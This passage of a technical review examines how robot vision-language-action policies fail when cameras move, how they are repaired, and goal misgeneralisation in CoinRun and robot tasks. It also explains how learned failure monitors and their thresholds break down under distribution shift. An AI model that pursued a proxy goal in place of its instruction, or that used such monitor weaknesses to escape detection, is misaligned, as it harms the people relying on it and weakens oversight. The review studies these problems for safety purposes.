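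The calculation follows the geometry of a simple camera. Suppose a patch is 100 pixels right of the image centre, its estimated depth is 2 m and the camera's focal length is 500 pixels. The patch then lies 100 × 2 / 500 = 0.4 m to the right of the line the camera points along. The layer uses the estimated camera position to convert this position into coordinates that should stay the same when the camera moves.

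3DTRL learns its depth and camera estimates while training on the main task, so it needs no labels for them, but nothing guarantees that they are physically correct. Shang and colleagues report that it improves image classification, action recognition and the matching of videos filmed from different angles, with little extra computation.

A robot policy can instead get its 3D information from a separate pretrained model. GeoAware-VLA replaces the usual image encoder with VGGT, a network trained to recover 3D structure from images. In tests by Heo and colleagues, it succeeded in 86.1% of tasks when the room camera moved, about as often as π0.5 trained on extra views. When the wrist camera moved, it succeeded in only 5.2%. The researchers suggest that the policy had tied its 3D features to the wrist camera's position. But this explanation does not predict that success would be lowest, at 1.6%,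 for the smallest movements of the wrist camera and reach 9.0% for the largest.

CamVLA, the model presented in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, changes the output of the policy. It predicts how the gripper should move relative to the camera and separately estimates the rotation R between the camera and the robot's base. A fixed calculation combines the two:

movement relative to the robot = R × movement relative to the camera

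If the camera has turned 15 degrees around the robot and the policy ignores this, the gripper ends up about 1.3 cm off course for every 5 cm it moves. The camera's position is not needed because it cancels out when a movement is calculated as the difference between two points. Training requires demonstrations from several cameras with known positions, but the trained policy needs only an ordinary image and an instruction.

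In simulation, the training cameras stood every 15 degrees in a half circle around the robot, and the test cameras stood between them, each within 5 degrees of a training camera. CamVLA raised the average success rate of π0 from 33.2% to 51.4% at the new positions and from 36.5% to 54.4% at the training positions. Most of the improvement at new positions therefore came from a policy that was also better at familiar ones, and the gap between the two only shrank from 3.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

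The real-robot results show a similar pattern. The policies were trained on demonstrations from five cameras and tested with three of those cameras rotated around the robot.

| Rotation from training position | π0 (%) | π0 with CamVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 |

CamVLA succeeded more often than the other policy at every angle, including familiar views. But both policies' success rates fell by almost 50 percentage points between 0 and 15 degrees. At 15 degrees, CamVLA kept 37% of its original success rate, compared with 25% for the other policy, but it still failed in most attempts.

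### Pairing two views of the same moment

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* adds a term to the training loss to teach a policy to choose the same action when it sees the same scene from different cameras. Training on many camera positions doesn't teach this directly. The study's 338,575 image pairs came from resetting a simulator to stored moments from LIBERO demonstrations and rendering each moment from the original camera and from a moved one. The robot, the objects and the correct action were identical within each pair.

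The policy was π0.5, which starts from random numbers and changes them in steps until they form an action. At each step, the network predicts the direction and size of the change, called the velocity. For each pair, both predictions start from the same random numbers, and the loss is

loss = (e₀² + e₁²) / 2 + λ(v₀ − v₁)²

where v₀ and v₁ are the velocities predicted from the original and moved cameras, e₀ and e₁ are their errors, and λ is 0.1.

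For example, suppose the correct velocity is 1.0 and the network predicts 1.2 from the original camera and 0.6 from the moved one. The errors are 0.2 and −0.4, so the first part of the loss is 0.10. It would also be about 0.10 if both predictions were 0.68, so ordinary training treats the two cases alike. The extra term adds 0.036 in the first case and nothing in the second. This term only penalizes disagreement between the views. It adds no information about the correct action, which is already the target for both.

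The table shows success with the original camera and under the LIBERO-Plus camera changes. The study blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so these figures aren't comparable with results from policies that use one.

| Training | Original camera (%) | Moved camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixed cameras, without pairs | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired views, ordinary loss | 93.6 | 79.8 |
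| Paired views, consistency term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Consistency term with mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the added views. Training on paired views with the ordinary loss raised success with a moved camera by 63 points compared with training on one camera. Adding the consistency term raised it by another 7.4 points. The mixed-camera policy scored lower, but it used a different dataset, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

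The pairs have to match because training on mismatched pairs, as in the last row, penalises the policy for taking different actions in situations that require them. This pushes it towards one average movement. Most existing robot datasets can't supply matching pairs, because they either have a single camera or show different attempts from different cameras. Collecting matching pairs on a real robot requires synchronised cameras.

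In this main test, the moved cameras in training came from the same range of positions as the test cameras, so 87.2% measures success on camera movements like those seen in training. The study also repeated the training with parts of that range removed. At positions beyond the training range, the consistency term still helped when the camera moved sideways around the scene, moved closer or farther away, or turned. The exception was height, where the policy with the consistency term, trained with a camera raised by 8 degrees, did worse than the ordinary policy at 15 degrees. Success from the original camera also fell in both restricted training runs.

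A real-robot test used three tasks, three training cameras and three new camera positions. From the new positions, success rose from 48 of 90 attempts (53.3%) to 67 of 90 (74.4%). From the training cameras, the two policies were almost equal, with 80 and 79 successes. The advantage was largest for the highest camera, which looked down most steeply, with 20 successes in 30 attempts compared with 11. This seems to conflict with the simulated result for height, but the training cameras on the real robot were placed differently, and each position had only 30 attempts.

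On the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, the consistency term raised success from 5 to 14 of 30 attempts. Many of the remaining failures happened just before contact, when the new view hid the thin headband or made its depth hard to judge, and consistency training can't recover details that the camera doesn't show.

### Correcting for the new camera at deployment

Heo and colleagues' method, AnyCamVLA, leaves the policy unchanged and alters its input. At each step, a view-synthesis model takes the current pictures and the positions of the old and new cameras, and renders what the old camera would have shown. The policy then acts on the rendered picture. Rendering two views takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second.

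When the room camera was moved, this rendering method raised π0.5's average success from 69.9% to 94.5% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 62.1% to 85.6%. When the wrist camera was moved, π0.5's success on the ten longest tasks rose from 28.6% to 88.6%. The tests included large room-camera movements, so the gains were not limited to positions near the original. The method doesn't reduce performance on the original view, because the robot can skip the rendering step when the camera is in its usual place.

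Rendering quality is crucial. The table compares ways of producing the original camera's view for π0.5 on the ten longest tasks. With the original camera itself, π0.5 succeeded 92.4% of the time on these tasks.

| Picture given to the policy | Average success, moved room camera (%) |
|---|---|
| New view, unchanged | 49.0 |
| New view, warped as if the scene were flat | 31.7 |
| New view, redrawn using exact depth | 81.1 |
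| View-synthesis model as pretrained | 33.2 |
| View-synthesis model fine-tuned on simulated scenes | 88.6 |

Without fine-tuning, the view-synthesis model gave worse results than no correction. It had been trained on videos of real homes, while the simulated scenes look different and use an unusual pair of cameras. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned it on views of 491 simulated scenes with other objects, which required no robot demonstrations. In effect, they adapted a much smaller model to the new images instead of adapting the policy.

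The pretrained view-synthesis model worked on a real robot without fine-tuning, and the robot's success rate stayed close to its rate from the training view. The test moved only one of two cameras, so the other still supplied a familiar view. The method can fail when a single camera is far from its training position or when something blocks much of the scene.

AnyCamVLA also requires the positions of both cameras to be known. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* argues that this requirement isn't met when a camera is handheld, drifting or remounted. Heo and colleagues did use handheld cameras, but they tracked them with printed markers on the table. A robot without such markers would need another way to detect that its camera had shifted.

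Li and colleagues correct the image encoder's features instead of the input image. The last section described the smaller of their two methods, which raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. The other, Feature Linear Adaptation, makes small changes to the layers inside the encoder by training 4.7 million parameters. It reached 90.8%, about the same as adapting the whole model.

Both methods need to train on one demonstration of each task from the new camera, so the results don't show what would happen if the camera moved again. Collecting these demonstrations is reasonable after a planned change to a workstation, but less so for a camera that slips every few days. The original weights stay frozen, so removing the correction restores the old policy for the old camera.

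### Missing information or unused information

A policy may fail after the camera moves because its pretrained features lack the information it needs, or because it didn't learn to use that information when it was fine-tuned on one camera. The second explanation fits the robot results better but doesn't account for all of them.

AnyCamVLA shows that pictures from new cameras contain enough information to act on. It doesn't test the features, because the view-synthesis model rebuilds the picture before the policy's encoder processes it. The small correction by Li and colleagues is more informative about the features. It can't add details to them, so the features from new cameras must already have contained most of what the policy needed.

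An appendix to the cross-view consistency study reports that, before settling on the consistency term, the researchers gave π0.5 additional features, derived from VGGT, that stay stable when the camera moves. Success with a moved camera was only 15.3%, no better than for a policy trained on one camera. Replacing the new features with those from a different scene, or with constant values, made little difference, so the policy had apparently learned to act from its usual features and ignore the new ones. When the researchers forced the policy to rely on the new features, it failed even from the original camera, which suggests that those features were not sufficient for control.

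Other results suggest that the features matter too. In one version of CamVLA, the part that estimates the camera's rotation used the image encoder's features, but training it could not change them. Its average error was 13.2 degrees, compared with 1.4 degrees when training could adjust the encoder. Precise information about the camera was therefore either missing from the features or hard to extract. The estimate used an average over all patches of the image, which may have discarded some of this information.

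Even when CamVLA received the correct camera rotation, its success rate from new camera positions fell from 52.3% to 26.3% as the spacing between training cameras increased from 15 to 45 degrees. The paper attributes this to changes in the visual features at unfamiliar angles. Wider spacing also meant fewer cameras, and each contributed the same number of demonstrations, so part of the drop may have come from having less data.

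In object recognition, missing information is a more plausible cause of the loss, since the models Ibrahim and colleagues tested already did badly on turned objects before fine-tuning. Omniview-Tuning improved accuracy, but it used millions of new images, so it may have added information about how objects look from other angles instead of helping the model use information it already had.

For robots, researchers could separate the two explanations by freezing the pretrained image encoder and fine-tuning only the rest of the policy on data from many cameras. If this policy handled new camera positions as well as a policy with a trainable encoder, the pretrained features must have contained the necessary information. If it did much worse, either the features lacked that information or the rest of the policy could not extract it.

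## Goal misgeneralisation

When a camera moved, the robots in the last two sections mostly failed by reaching roughly the right place without completing the grasp. A trained system can also fail by doing the wrong task well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They say goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward.

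*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any trained model and also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. Under the paper's provisional definition, a model is capable if a little further tuning would make it do that task well. In both definitions of goal misgeneralisation, "goal" describes behaviour, so the model doesn't need to represent the goal or want anything.

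### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

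The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels, getting the coin and going right earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Counting collected coins understates the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study with the same amount of training, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline program that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's 3.63-point lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

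In a similar check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version of the experiment. Their agent still earned almost the same reward, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so it may have responded to the coin a little. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks.

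Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels reduced goal misgeneralisation, apparently to about a third of its earlier rate. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the test. This fits the earlier point about overlap between datasets.

Some tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

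### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

An agent can also fail in new conditions by no longer doing anything useful. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in slides on their work by changing the contrast of the image that an agent receives in CoinRun.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, often alongside a partner program that already followed that order. When they turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the picture upright but gave the agent a partner that used a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully past the obstacles and lost points at almost every sphere. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the lost points.

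Four questions help to separate the two failures. They combine the criteria of Shah and colleagues with the baseline from CoinRun:

1. Does the system do badly at the intended task in the new conditions, once successes that would happen by accident are discounted?
2. Is its behaviour still skilled, for example in avoiding obstacles or grasping objects?
3. Is there some other, non-trivial task at which it is doing nearly as well as possible?
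4. Could it do the intended task in these conditions, perhaps after a little tuning?

If all four answers are yes, the failure is goal misgeneralisation. If the second or third answer is no, it is better described as lost competence.

The third question is the hardest, because someone can always invent a goal afterwards that fits what the system did. Naming the suspected goal first and then testing it against an alternative helps. In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" was the better description.

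They also turned the second and third questions into a calculation. Given a record of an agent's moves τ, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agent(τ), the probability of those moves if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over possible goals
- p_device(τ), their probability if the agent only reacts in a fixed way to what is directly in front of it, averaged over possible sets of reactions

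If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is pursuing a goal is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). Langosco and colleagues calculated this for paths they had constructed in a small grid to represent each failure. The probability was 0.9999 for paths leading directly to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. It was also 0.9999 for a path to the correct goal, so a high probability indicates a wrong goal only when the reward is also low. The calculation is impractical for most real robots because there are too many possible goals.

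### Robots that carry on with the old target

A vision-language-action model gets its goal from an instruction, so changing the instruction in the same scene should change what the robot does. Fei and colleagues tested this in LIBERO-Plus by naming a different object in the scene. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", and the robot succeeded only if it picked up the sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the drop was especially severe for OpenVLA-OFT. In the attempts the researchers examined, the model still tended to carry out the original task.

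In another test, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object tasks, and its success fell significantly only on the long tasks. This helps explain the first test, since the model could apparently tell what to do on the Object tasks from the picture alone. Carrying on with the usual task isn't a failure when the robot has no other instruction to follow.

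The first test closely resembles CoinRun. If a given scene always comes with the same instruction in training, "do what the instruction says" and "do what is usual in this scene" lead to the same movements, so the demonstrations, though correct, don't distinguish between the two rules. When the instruction changes, the rules require different movements, and the robot does what is usual in the scene.

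The evidence is less complete than for CoinRun. The success rate would also be near zero if the new instruction confused the model and the arm moved aimlessly. The evidence for a wrong goal is that the robot still reached for the original object, but Fei and colleagues describe this as a tendency and give no rate. A better test would record how often the robot picks up the original object, the new object or nothing. The fourth question is also partly open. The model had learned to handle groceries, so it could probably grasp the sauce, but it may not have practised doing so from that position.

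It is safer to conclude that these models often fail to switch to a new target than to conclude, as Fei and colleagues do, that almost all of them ignore instructions. OpenVLA lost 50 points and π0 lost 33 when the instructions were reworded, which could not happen if the words had no effect. These drops show that the models are sensitive to wording, though not that they follow instructions correctly.

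### Why a moved camera is usually a different failure

If a policy closes the gripper short of a cup after the camera moves, it still has the correct target but lacks the skill to reach it. Saying that its goal was to grasp the empty spot would only restate the error. The agent that got stuck when its picture was upside down failed in much the same way.

The small correction by Li and colleagues restored most of π0.5's success after a camera move, so by the standard of Shah and colleagues the model was still capable of the tasks. The fourth question alone therefore would not distinguish its failure from goal misgeneralisation. The two differ because π0.5 was not doing some other task well.

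Moving the target object, which also harmed several models in LIBERO-Plus, can cause either goal misgeneralisation or a loss of competence. If the arm goes directly to the object's old position and grasps there, it behaves like the agent that goes to the corner of the maze when the cheese is elsewhere. If it hesitates between the two positions, it has lost competence. The success rate is the same in both cases, so only the arm's path can distinguish them.

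The two failures have the same cause: the training data fit more than one rule, and the model learns one that works only in training. If that rule gives the wrong distance, the robot fails at the task and may knock over the bottle it was reaching for. A robot whose rule picks the wrong target is still skilled, so it could reliably fetch the wrong bottle and hand someone cleaning fluid instead of water.

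In image classifiers, goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from a loss of capability. Shah and colleagues count some classifier errors as goal misgeneralisation, including those of a network that learned to detect snow instead of wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Langosco and colleagues point out that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in classifiers because they don't act over time. On Shah and colleagues' broader view, a network that treats an unusual angle as evidence against "chair" has also learned the wrong task, whereas one that gives scattered wrong answers for overturned chairs has only lost accuracy. Most of the viewpoint results in the earlier sections don't show which of these happened.

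### When the camera angle tells the robot what to do

A change of viewpoint can cause goal misgeneralisation if the training data link each viewpoint to a task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this on a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on one instruction paired with the view from camera A and another paired with the view from camera B. When they gave the model the second instruction with the view from camera A, the robot carried out the first task, which it had learned to associate with that camera.

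Both camera angles and both instructions were familiar, and only their combination was new. The failure therefore can't be due to an unfamiliar view, and it meets the test for a wrong goal much better than a miss after a camera move does.

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add demonstrations of a third task, with a different object, recorded from both cameras. The other was to use an image-generation model to produce each camera's view of the other camera's demonstrations. The table shows the results for new combinations of camera and instruction. The shortcut score is a human rating of how strongly the robot tended to do the task linked to the camera, where 0 is best.

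| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from one camera | 0.6 | 20 |
| With a third task from both cameras | 0 | 75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55 |

The first remedy helped even though the added demonstrations didn't show either original task from its missing angle. They only showed that the camera angle doesn't always determine the task. However, they also gave the model more data, and the experiment used only one robot and a few objects.

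The study measures how strongly viewpoint and task are linked with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if knowing one tells you nothing about the other and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within each dataset, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, combined freely, each contributes 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a picture comes from, but it no longer reveals which of the four tasks to do.

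Adding viewpoints can therefore make matters worse if each one comes with its own task. If ten tasks are divided equally between two viewpoints, the link between task and viewpoint is 0.46. Giving each task its own viewpoint increases the number of viewpoints fivefold but raises the link to 1. Xing and colleagues made this change in simulation with MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and its success on new combinations fell to zero. When training on more views, as recommended in the previous section, each task should appear from several of them.

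Other simulated tests widened the range of viewpoints within each dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. Both changes weakened the shortcut. The models stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one, so a model's success rate can stay at zero while it goes from pursuing the wrong goal to completing neither task.

The same problem may affect pretraining. Large robot collections combine many smaller datasets, each recorded with its own robot, room and cameras. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on one such collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which was a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues did not identify which visual cue caused this, so camera angle is only one possible cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also describes tasks becoming tied to scenes,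 robots and camera set-ups, and notes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

### Training on the cases that separate two goals

The remedies so far add examples in which the intended goal and the simpler one lead to different actions. To add them deliberately, researchers must first guess the simpler goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that searches for such examples automatically.

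Ordinary training maximises average reward, and rare examples have little influence on an average. Suppose the cheese is in the corner of 99% of training mazes, and reaching it earns 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 out of a possible 1. If training stops whenever the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an outcome is possible whenever the share of examples that distinguish the two goals, here mazes with the cheese elsewhere, is no larger than this tolerance. The proof doesn't establish how likely the outcome is, and in CoinRun a 2% share of such examples was enough to help a great deal.

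Their alternative uses regret, the reward that an agent misses in a particular maze:

regret = best possible reward in the maze − reward the agent earns there

Minimax regret training minimises the agent's largest regret. The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. A second program chooses mazes with high regret, so it keeps presenting these mazes until the agent learns to go to the cheese. In theory, an agent within 0.02 of the best minimax result must also average within 0.02 of the best possible reward in any mixture of the available mazes.

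In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random mazes. They still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal, because they did not always find the solution the theory describes. The guarantee also requires that the training program can generate the separating cases and that the reward in those cases is correct.

Both conditions are easier to meet in a maze than in a kitchen. A simulator could pair each scene with several instructions and each instruction with several cameras, but it would need a reliable check that the robot had moved the named object. Most vision-language-action models also learn from demonstrations and receive no reward, so the closest equivalent would be to record demonstrations of the combinations on which a policy does worst. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations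 and raised its success rate with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. Their main results for that model include tests with reworded instructions but none with a different target object, so they don't show whether it had also learned to pick up the tomato sauce when the instruction named it.

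## Learned monitors outside their training distribution

A learned monitor can reduce the harm from a robot's mistakes, such as closing its gripper beside a cup or fetching the wrong bottle, if it catches them in time. Such monitors score a system's inputs, internal activations or outputs and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. But a monitor also learns from a particular set of data, so moving the camera could make both the robot and its monitor less reliable. Monitors can lose most of their ability to catch problems when conditions change, although the clearest measurements of this come from longer text inputs and there is little evidence on viewpoint changes.

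### How a shift changes the alarms

Suppose a monitor's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for failures. With a threshold of 2.33, the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases and catches 75% of failures. The table shows what happens if new conditions change the scores while the threshold stays the same.

| Conditions | False alarms (%) | Failures caught (%) |
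|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 75 |
| Harmless scores rise by 1.5 | 20 | 75 |
| Failure scores fall by 1.5 | 1 | 20 |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 20 | 98.5 |

The shifts in the second and third rows are equal in size, but one leads people to stop a robot that is working well, and the other causes the monitor to miss most failures.

The last row shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which published results often include. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50%. In the example, AUROC is 98% under familiar conditions and stays there when all the scores rise, because failures and harmless cases are as far apart as before. But false alarms become 20 times as common. A high AUROC with a new camera therefore doesn't show that the old threshold still works.

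### Detecting unfamiliar images

The first kind of monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, scores how unfamiliar an image is. A common version works as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns the training images into features.
2. The detector records the mean of these features and how much they vary, separately and together.
3. For a new image, it measures how far the features are from the mean, relative to their usual variation.
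4. It raises an alarm if this distance is above a threshold.

The measure in the third step is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the new image's feature list, μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4, and a new image is 2 above the mean on both. The squared distance is (2/0.5)² + (2/4)² = 16.25, nearly all of it from the first feature, which normally changes very little.

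An image can be unfamiliar because of its content or its appearance, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as two independent kinds of shift. A bicycle is new content for a system that has never learned the category. A street at night contains familiar things that look different, and a chair seen from above is likewise a familiar object with a changed appearance.

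Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed that a detector should flag new content but tolerate changed appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, applies the same rule, so a blurry picture of a dog still counts as in-distribution if dogs are a known category. Yang and colleagues' method combines a score from high-level features, which reflect both content and style, with a score from low-level image statistics, which reflect only style. Combining them is meant to cancel the style and leave the content.

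This cancellation may work less well when the viewpoint changes. Turning a chair on its side changes its outline and hides some of its parts, but the colours and textures stay much the same, so the low-level score would change little, leaving little to cancel.

Many detectors have reacted more strongly to appearance than to content. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors were better at flagging drawings and other renditions of known categories (ImageNet-R) than photographs of new categories, even when the two sets were about equally similar to the training images. The comparison concerns style, so it doesn't show how the same detectors would react to a new camera angle.

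Tolerating every change of appearance would also be a poor goal for a safety monitor. The fine-tuned models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested recognised only about a third of objects in new poses. If a detector accepts an overturned chair because it is still a chair, it gives no warning that the classifier is likely to get it wrong. A safety monitor needs to predict whether the system will fail, and an unfamiliar appearance is only one clue.

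### Recognising unusual viewpoints from features

The most direct visual evidence comes from Michalkiewicz and colleagues. Their measure of feature instability, described in an earlier section, compares a view with neighbouring views, which a deployed system usually doesn't have. They therefore trained a classifier to predict from a single view's features whether that view was stable, and tested it on other objects.

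On the rendered products in ABO, the classifier was right for 81.7% of views with MAE features and 96.6% with features from DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look. Accuracy with the other seven models fell in between. On the real videos in CO3D, accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 77.1%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the more varied backgrounds and lighting in CO3D. They also used only the features to split the unstable views into accidental views and others.

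The features therefore contain a usable signal that a view is unusual. The usefulness of an alarm based on that signal depends on how rare such views are. By definition, only about 3% of views in each collection were unstable, so a classifier that labeled every view "stable" would be right 97% of the time on the full set. The reported accuracies are meaningful only if the test contained a more even mix of stable and unstable views, which seems likely.

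Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 90% of stable views and 90% of unstable ones. Among 1,000 ordinary views, 30 of them unstable, it would flag 27 unstable views and 97 stable ones. Only 22% of its alarms would be for unstable views, and the system might still name the object correctly in many of those.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on images from the same collection. They did not report training a classifier on ABO renders and testing it on CO3D videos, which would show whether the signal holds when conditions change.

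### Predicting robot failures

The second kind of monitor watches a robot as it works and estimates whether the attempt will fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA):

1. The robot attempts several tasks, and a label records whether each whole attempt succeeded.
2. At each step, the monitor takes features from the VLA's final layer, just before they become an action.
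3. A small network converts them into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number up in failed attempts and down in successful ones.
4. The monitor adds up the numbers and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold for that point in the attempt.

If the first four scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, they total 1.8. An attempt that scored 0.1 at each of the four steps would total only 0.4.

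The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of successful attempts. At each point in time, the threshold is their average score plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful attempt should stay below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee requires the new attempts to come from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so moving the camera can invalidate it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch.

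*SAFE* tested monitors on tasks missing from their training data. The table shows AUROC averaged over four combinations of robot policy and simulator. The two distance methods score an attempt as more likely to fail if its features are far from those of earlier successes and close to those of earlier failures.

| Monitor | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, with the small network described above | 81.4 | 78.0 |
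| Cosine distance to the nearest examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |

On average, the three monitors were almost equal on familiar tasks but 10 points apart on new ones. In the SimplerEnv simulator, the Mahalanobis score fell from 88.4% to 52.8%, close to guessing, while SAFE's fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. SimplerEnv had only one new task for each of two robots, so its figures are less certain than the averages. A test on familiar tasks would still have helped little in choosing among the monitors.

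Other monitors learn only from successful attempts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one called FAIL-Detect. Its best-performing failure score comes from a network that learns to turn image features and robot joint positions from those attempts into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce values that are too large for that distribution, so the score is the squared size of the network's output.

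A monitor can also check the robot's planned movements. Many policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of the old plan should roughly match the first 8 of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which uses a method called STAC to compare the overlapping parts of many sampled plans. Large differences suggest erratic behaviour. Alongside STAC, Sentinel runs a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress.

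*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the combined Sentinel monitor detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. This overall detection rate doesn't isolate the effect of a moved camera or measure how often Sentinel raised false alarms.

### Failure detectors after a camera bump

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect in four simulated tasks by raising the third-person camera 10 cm partway through each attempt, as if someone had bumped it. The success rate fell from 85% to 63% when two arms had to pass a hammer between them, from 98% to 84% when the robot moved a can, and from 77% to 53% when it assembled a frame for hanging tools.

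They set the alarm thresholds using successful attempts with the original camera and kept them after the bump. They report that these thresholds worked well in both conditions. The best score for each simulated test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successful attempts it doesn't flag. The monitors still made many errors, but the bump didn't make them useless.

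Their second measure, weighted accuracy, is harder to compare across conditions:

weighted accuracy = success rate × share of failures caught + failure rate × share of successes left alone

The bump changes both rates, so this score can change even if the monitor doesn't. On the tool-hanging task, STAC's weighted accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.47 after the bump. A monitor that caught 4% of failures and never raised a false alarm would have gone from 0.26 to 0.49 in the same conditions, so the rise is not evidence that STAC worked better with the moved camera.

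Bumping the camera during an attempt may also be a mild test. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested three robot policies on 1,000 camera changes, comparing moves made before the start with moves made during the task. All three policies succeeded more often when the camera moved during the task. One of them, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of attempts when the camera stayed in place. With the changes reduced to a quarter of their full size, it succeeded in 51.7% when the camera moved during the task and 36.0% when it moved before the start. Remounting a camera overnight may therefore cause more failures than the bump Xu and colleagues simulated, and the monitor would have to work from unfamiliar images throughout the attempt.

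The learned scores also call for caution because they sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score would change little when the camera moves, which could explain why the old thresholds still worked. But it could also miss failures visible only in the images.

The old thresholds worked much less well on real robots when the starting conditions changed. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel that lay next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. Most of the monitoring methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

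Thresholds based on successful attempts in the new conditions worked better, but those attempts take time to collect. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues used 17 successes, 13 of them to set the margin. The robot succeeded in 58% of attempts, so collecting 17 successes would take about 29 attempts. Thirteen successes are also too few for a strict 5% limit on false alarms. Even if the margin is as wide as the largest deviation among them, the next successful attempt has a 1 in 14 chance, about 7%, of exceeding it.

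A different method did fairly well with a new object on a real robot. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86.2% and a balanced accuracy of 82.5% when the robot had to pick up an unfamiliar black cup. The test had only 30 successes and 20 failures, and the camera did not move.

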